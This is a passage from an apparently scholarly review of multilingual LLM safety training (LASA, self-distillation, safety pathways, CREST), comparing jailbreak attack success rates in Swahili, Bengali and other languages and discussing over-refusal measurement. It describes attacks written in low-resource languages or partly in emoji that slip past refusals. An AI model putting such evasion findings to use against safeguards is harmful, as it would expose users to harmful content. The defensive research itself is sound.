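The earliest experiments used marginal alignment. In *Adversarial Deep Averaging Networks for Cross-Lingual Sentiment Classification*, Xilun Chen and colleagues (2018) applied domain-adversarial training to languages, using labelled English reviews and unlabelled Chinese or Arabic ones. Their network classified the sentiment of Chinese and Arabic reviews more accurately than one trained only on English. Alignment does not guarantee this improvement, because an encoder can match the feature distributions of two languages perfectly and still reverse the labels in one of them.

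Large multilingual encoders then set a stronger baseline, since pretraining alone already gave many translations similar vectors. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?*, tested whether further alignment helped. They trained encoders on translated sentence pairs, using earlier methods and a new one, and averaged results on four tasks over several random seeds. The alignment methods gave no robust gain, and switching to a better encoder helped more than any of them.

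These methods aligned meaning, so mismatched classes cannot explain the negative result. Pretraining may already have brought the languages so close that other sources of error mattered more. Refusal has more room to improve, because a model can understand a language fairly well and still miss most harmful requests in it.

### Detecting harm where meaning dominates

Safety training usually teaches a model which text to produce without constraining which internal features it uses to decide. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead tied refusal to one middle layer. To find it, they computed two silhouette scores at every layer, one with activations grouped by language and one with each request grouped with its translations. They chose the layer where the translation score exceeded the language score by the most. In seven Llama and Qwen models, this layer was between 44% and 68% of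 the way through the network.

They then froze the model and trained a small classifier at that layer to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using only English, Chinese and Korean. Finally, they trained the model to use the classifier's output. When the classifier detects harm, the system adds a written instruction to refuse.

This design makes a bound at the middle layer more relevant than it was for Sarvam-30B, because the classifier at the chosen layer directly influences refusal. But Yang and colleagues did not compute a bound. A silhouette score does not measure divergence, because translations can cluster together even when a linear classifier can still identify the language.

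The table shows attack success rates for Swahili and Bengali, which were not used in the safety training. The middle row for each model shows the best result in each column from six standard training methods, which used the same three languages.

| Model and training | Swahili, MultiJail | Swahili, HarmBench | Bengali, MultiJail | Bengali, HarmBench | Average, ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
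| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 46% | 58% | 39% | 65% | 24.7% |
| Best standard method | 19% | 23% | 9% | 15% | 4.4% |
| LASA | 8% | 16% | 5% | 17% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 56% | 86% | 27% | 52% | 18.8% |
| Best standard method | 44% | 56% | 11% | 14% | 7.0% |
| LASA | 13% | 25% | 5% | 16% | 4.1% |

For Llama, a standard method produced more than 90% of the average improvement. LASA's main advantage was in Swahili, where standard training left Qwen's attack success rate on MultiJail at 44–57%. On the Bengali version of HarmBench, LASA did slightly worse than the best standard method.

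The most direct test of the theory was to move the classifier to other layers of Llama. Average attack success rose as the classifier moved towards the input or the output, and reached 8.0% at the final layer. This is consistent with errors growing with the distance between languages. But layers also differ in how well they represent harm, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the divergence from that of the ideal joint error.

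In the Qwen2.5 family, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's general knowledge score in Swahili, then levelled off. This result concerns the ideal joint error more directly, because if a model barely understands a request, no classifier reading its activations can judge the request well, and alignment cannot supply the missing information. The fitted curve matched the data closely (R² = 0.988), but it has three free parameters and the paper lists only six model sizes.

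The same limit appeared when Yang and colleagues tested requests written partly in emoji. With LASA, the attack success rate was 3% when the emoji's harmful meaning was plain and 11% when the model had to infer it. With one standard method, the rate was 4% when the model had to infer the meaning.

The Swahili figures are uncertain. Nearly all the results are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 prompts per language, so a measured 13% could reflect a true rate of 7% to 21%. The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human labels on 80% of Swahili replies, compared with 96.5% across all ten languages.

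### Copying the model's behaviour in English

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, used one model as both teacher and student. The student receives a harmful request in the target language. The teacher receives the same request with its English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in the target language. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next word fragment towards the teacher's, with extra weight where the teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs. The method needs translated requests but no example answers.

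The first step in the proof of the bound by Ben-David and colleagues explains why this could work. With the teacher in place of the ideal classifier,

ε_T(student) ≤ ε_T(teacher) + ε_T(student, teacher),

where the last term is how often the two make different decisions on target requests. The inequality contains neither a divergence between languages nor λ, and one can measure the last term without labels. The teacher was also fairly safe. Its average attack success rate on MultiJail was 5.7% for Qwen3-8B and 3.8% for Llama-3-8B, compared with about 21% for both models without the extra information.

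The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The table shows results on MultiJail, including two languages outside that set.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, Swahili | Llama-3-8B, Javanese | Llama-3-8B, ten languages | Qwen3-8B, Swahili | Qwen3-8B, Javanese | Qwen3-8B, ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 39.4% | 21.2% | 94.9% | 19.7% | 21.7% |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 50.8% | 6.4% | 8.5% | 96.2% | 35.9% | 17.1% |
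| DPO | 53.3% | 6.7% | 8.4% | 94.9% | 23.2% | 19.5% |
| Self-distillation on the teacher's answers | 6.0% | 11.1% | 2.9% | 63.8% | 17.5% | 9.9% |
| Self-distillation on the student's answers | 4.1% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 67.6% | 16.8% | 10.0% |

Llama improved greatly in Swahili. Qwen3 improved much less, with its attack success rate falling from 94.9% to 63.8%, but Qin and colleagues counted invalid replies, such as repetitive or irrelevant text, as successful attacks. After training, 57.1% of Qwen3's replies were invalid and only 6.7% were unsafe. The paper gives no such breakdown for the original model, so the drop doesn't measure how much harmful content the training prevented.

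The study is also hard to compare with LASA because the two count attack successes differently. Both tested the original Qwen2.5-7B on MultiJail, but its attack success rate in Swahili was 99% in one study and 56% in the other. Yang and colleagues' judge could label a reply only safe or unsafe. After self-distillation, 5.7% or 13.7% of the model's Swahili replies were unsafe, depending on the variant, compared with 13% for LASA.

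The choice of judge also affects the comparison with older methods. On a second test set, with GPT-4o as judge, Qwen3's average attack success rate was 6.5% and 7.6% for the two self-distillation variants, and 9.1% for an earlier distillation method. With GPT-5.5 judging the same replies, the rates were 4.8%, 4.2% and 4.6%. The improvement over the original model was large with both judges, but the two variants' lead over the earlier method nearly disappeared with GPT-5.5.

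Qin and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's predictions. In the six languages outside the training set, the average divergence fell by 30% for Llama and 33% for Qwen3. Attack success in those languages fell by 85–91% for Llama but by only 44% for Qwen3. Divergence and attack success fell together, but the drop in divergence did not predict how much attack success fell.

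These distances would not give a useful guarantee either. By Pinsker's inequality, the student's and teacher's refusal probabilities differ by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence for the whole reply. Once KL reaches 2, this limit is 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. For Llama, the average divergence after training was 0.228 per word fragment in the unseen languages, or about 31 over a reply of 136 fragments, the average length during training. To guarantee that the two probabilities are within 10 percentage points of each other, KL would have to be at most 0.02.

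When Qin and colleagues withheld the English translation of the request from Llama's teacher, the student's average attack success rate rose from 2.0% to 8.0%. When they instead gave the teacher ready-made refusals, so that the student copied those rather than answers based on the request's meaning, the attack success rate was 11.6%. The student also scored only 18.6% on a multilingual knowledge test, compared with 48.2% under the full method.

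### Updating only what the languages share

Another approach targets the parts of the network that several languages already use for refusal. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for units that contributed to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then linked two units in neighbouring layers if they tended to become active together on harmful requests or if changing one affected the other. They call the linked units a safety pathway.

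Disabling the units shared by English and another language raised Qwen3-8B's average attack success rate from 32.5% to 91.7% on one benchmark. Disabling the same number of random units left the rate almost unchanged. The shared units therefore have a causal role in refusal, but this alone doesn't mean that training them in English will improve refusal in other languages.

A first-order approximation gives the condition. Let g_S and g_T be the directions in which the safety losses for English and the target language rise fastest, restricted to the shared parameters. If training gives weight α to target-language examples and takes a small step of size η, the target loss changes by about

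−η · (g_S · g_T + α‖g_T‖²).

Suppose g_S = (1, 0) and g_T = (0.6, 0.8). A step of 0.1 on English data alone lowers the target loss by 0.06. If g_T is instead (−0.6, 0.8), the same step raises the target loss by 0.06, even though the two languages use the same parameters. With target examples added at α = 1, the target loss falls by 0.04.

Overlap alone is therefore not enough, and English training can make refusal worse in another language. Miao and colleagues checked the condition indirectly, by comparing how individual units responded to harmful and harmless requests in each language. The patterns agreed more on shared pathways than on random ones, but Miao and colleagues did not measure agreement between the gradients themselves. The formula also applies only to a single small training step, whereas the generalization bounds cover the finished model.

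The training updated only the English pathway, less than 1% of each model's parameters, using harmful requests and refusals in English and in translation. On MultiJail, the average attack success rate over five languages fell from 34.9% to 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 12.3% to 2.3% for Gemma-2-9B. For Qwen3, training a random set of parameters of the same size was much less effective, with a rate of 26.9% compared with 8.3% for the English pathway. But for Gemma, LoRA, a common way of training a small number of added parameters, did about as well as training the English pathway, with a rate of 2.5%.

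Training on English data alone lowered Gemma's rate to 3.9%, so most of the improvement did not need target-language examples. Qwen3's rate after English-only training was 23.4%. The paper compares this with a starting rate of 15.2%, which would mean that English training made the model less safe, but another table lists a starting rate of 28.1%, with the same 8.3% after full training. The two starting rates are supposedly averages over different sets of languages, so it is unclear whether English training helped or harmed Qwen3.

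### Choosing the source languages

A developer can also change the training languages while keeping the same method. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested this with 12 European languages. The experiments started from Llama models whose refusals other developers had removed, then used DPO to restore the refusals. The table gives attack success rates for six higher-resource languages, such as English and Spanish, and six lower-resource ones, such as Slovak and Latvian.

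| Training languages | Training examples | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

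The paper concludes that training only on English is not enough. After English training, attacks on the larger model still succeeded 19.8% of the time in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. But the twelve-language training set had twelve times as many examples as the English one, so the amount of data could explain part of the difference between their results. In the smaller model, English training worked better for the lower-resource languages than training on all twelve languages.

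The smaller model may have refused more reliably partly because it switched languages. After English training, it often answered in English, and the share of replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English prevents the harm but may be useless to a user who cannot read it.

The researchers also trained the smaller model on each language separately and tested it in all twelve. They report better transfer between related languages, and some pairs support this. The model trained on Slovak had its lowest attack success rate in Czech, and the model trained on Portuguese had its lowest in Spanish. But the choice of training language mattered more than its relatedness to the test language. Training on English or French gave lower attack success rates in Polish, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian than training on any other Slavic language did.

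Transfer between English and Latvian was also very uneven. After training in English, attacks in Latvian succeeded 6.2% of the time, while after training in Latvian, attacks in English succeeded 35.0% of the time. As with Bashkir, a symmetric distance cannot explain the difference. The difference could reflect the quality of the examples, which the researchers generated separately in each language, or how well the model already understood English.

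In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) used distances between languages to choose the source languages for a separate safety filter. They translated a set of harmful requests into 100 languages, averaged a multilingual encoder's vectors for each language, and grouped the averages into eight clusters. The distance between two of these averages is a simple form of the MMD. They then chose one or two languages from each cluster, 13 in all, and trained the encoder on them to label text as safe or unsafe.

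CREST fits the standard theory better than a chatbot because it is a yes/no classifier trained on labelled source data. Choosing source languages this way is meant to give every target language a nearby source. But proximity in the original encoder does not guarantee that harm is represented the same way in both languages, and training changes the encoder. Bansal and Mishra report that CREST outperformed filters of similar size and was competitive with much larger ones. CREST was trained on Swahili, among other languages, so its Swahili results are not evidence of transfer to an unseen language.

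### Unseen languages and over-refusal

To test whether refusal training transfers across languages, a study must evaluate the model in languages that had no safety training, using harmless requests as well as harmful ones. None of the five studies fully meets both requirements.

| Study | Test languages outside its safety training | Test of over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Seven of ten | None |
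| Qin and colleagues | Six of ten | Mentioned, but no results in the tables |
| Miao and colleagues | None in the main results; five in a separate test, each left out in turn | XSTest and general-knowledge questions |
| *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* | Eleven of twelve after training on one language | None in the main experiments |
| Bansal and Mishra | Eleven lower-resource languages | Partial, through safe examples in some test sets |

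All the models had been pretrained on many of the languages described here as "unseen", and most had already received safety training from their developers. Meta lists Italian and Thai among the languages that Llama 3.1 supports, so LASA's results in those languages do not show transfer to a language without any safety training. The search for LASA's middle layer also appears to have used Swahili and Bengali translations. Unsupervised adaptation allows this because it assumes access to unlabelled target data, but it would not be possible for a language discovered only after release.

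In a leave-one-out test, Miao and colleagues removed each of five languages from training in turn. Gemma's average attack success rate on the missing language fell from 10.1% before training to 3.9% after. The improvement in Bengali, from 13.0% to 7.3%, is less certain because the main results list a starting rate of 20.3% for the same model on the same benchmark. The researchers did not run this test on Llama or Qwen3, which started with higher attack success rates.

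The lack of harmless test prompts matters most for the self-distillation study. On MultiJail, the trained Llama student had a lower attack success rate than the teacher it copied, 2.0–2.9% compared with 3.8%. The student may have learned to recognise harm more consistently or become more likely to refuse anything suspicious. Its scores in mathematics and general knowledge changed little, but such tests can miss this kind of over-refusal. The same uncertainty applies to LASA, whose classifier could cause the model to refuse a harmless request.

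Miao and colleagues found mixed results when they tested for over-refusal. On XSTest's harmless questions, refusals fell from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama and rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3. These rates are consistent with a single set of 250 questions, apparently the original English ones, so over-refusal in Swahili or Bengali could be quite different. Refusals of multilingual exam questions stayed below 0.6%, but few exam questions resemble harmful requests.

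CREST's scores give limited evidence about false alarms because of the benchmarks used. HarmBench and StrongReject contain only harmful requests, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on them. Some of the other main test sets include safe text, but their non-English versions are machine translations, which may differ from what speakers of Hausa or Pashto write. Bansal and Mishra also tested CREST on existing multilingual benchmarks, but they report one score per benchmark, pooled over its languages, which could hide frequent false alarms in any one language.

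### When the training signal is missing

All these methods rely on telling good answers from bad ones during training. Many developers do this with a reward model, a separate model whose scores determine which behaviour training strengthens. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, presented at ICML 2026 by Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, puts reward-model accuracy in low-resource languages at 49–50%, which it compares to a coin flip.

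Accuracy here normally means how often the reward model scores the better of two answers higher. If it is right with probability a, right choices outnumber wrong ones by 2a − 1 as a share of all pairs. At 75% accuracy, this surplus is half of all pairs. At 50% it is zero, and adding more pairs does not help. The error would then come from the training labels, so bringing the languages closer would not fix it. The usual bounds assume that the source labels are correct.

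The slides by Lucas and colleagues do not identify the reward models, the languages or the test behind the figure, so the figure is best treated as a hypothesis. A reward model could also be near chance on preferences in general but much more accurate when choosing between a refusal and a harmful answer. A developer could easily check this by translating pairs of safe and unsafe answers and counting how often the reward model prefers the safe one.

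The experiments above mostly avoid the problem. LASA's classifier learns from labelled requests in three well-resourced languages, and self-distillation uses the model's own response to the English version of a request, so neither needs a reward model that works in Swahili. But for a request with no English counterpart, such as one about *jeonse* fraud, self-distillation has no translation to give the teacher, and LASA's training data may not include a similar example. Someone who knows the local harm would have to label such requests.
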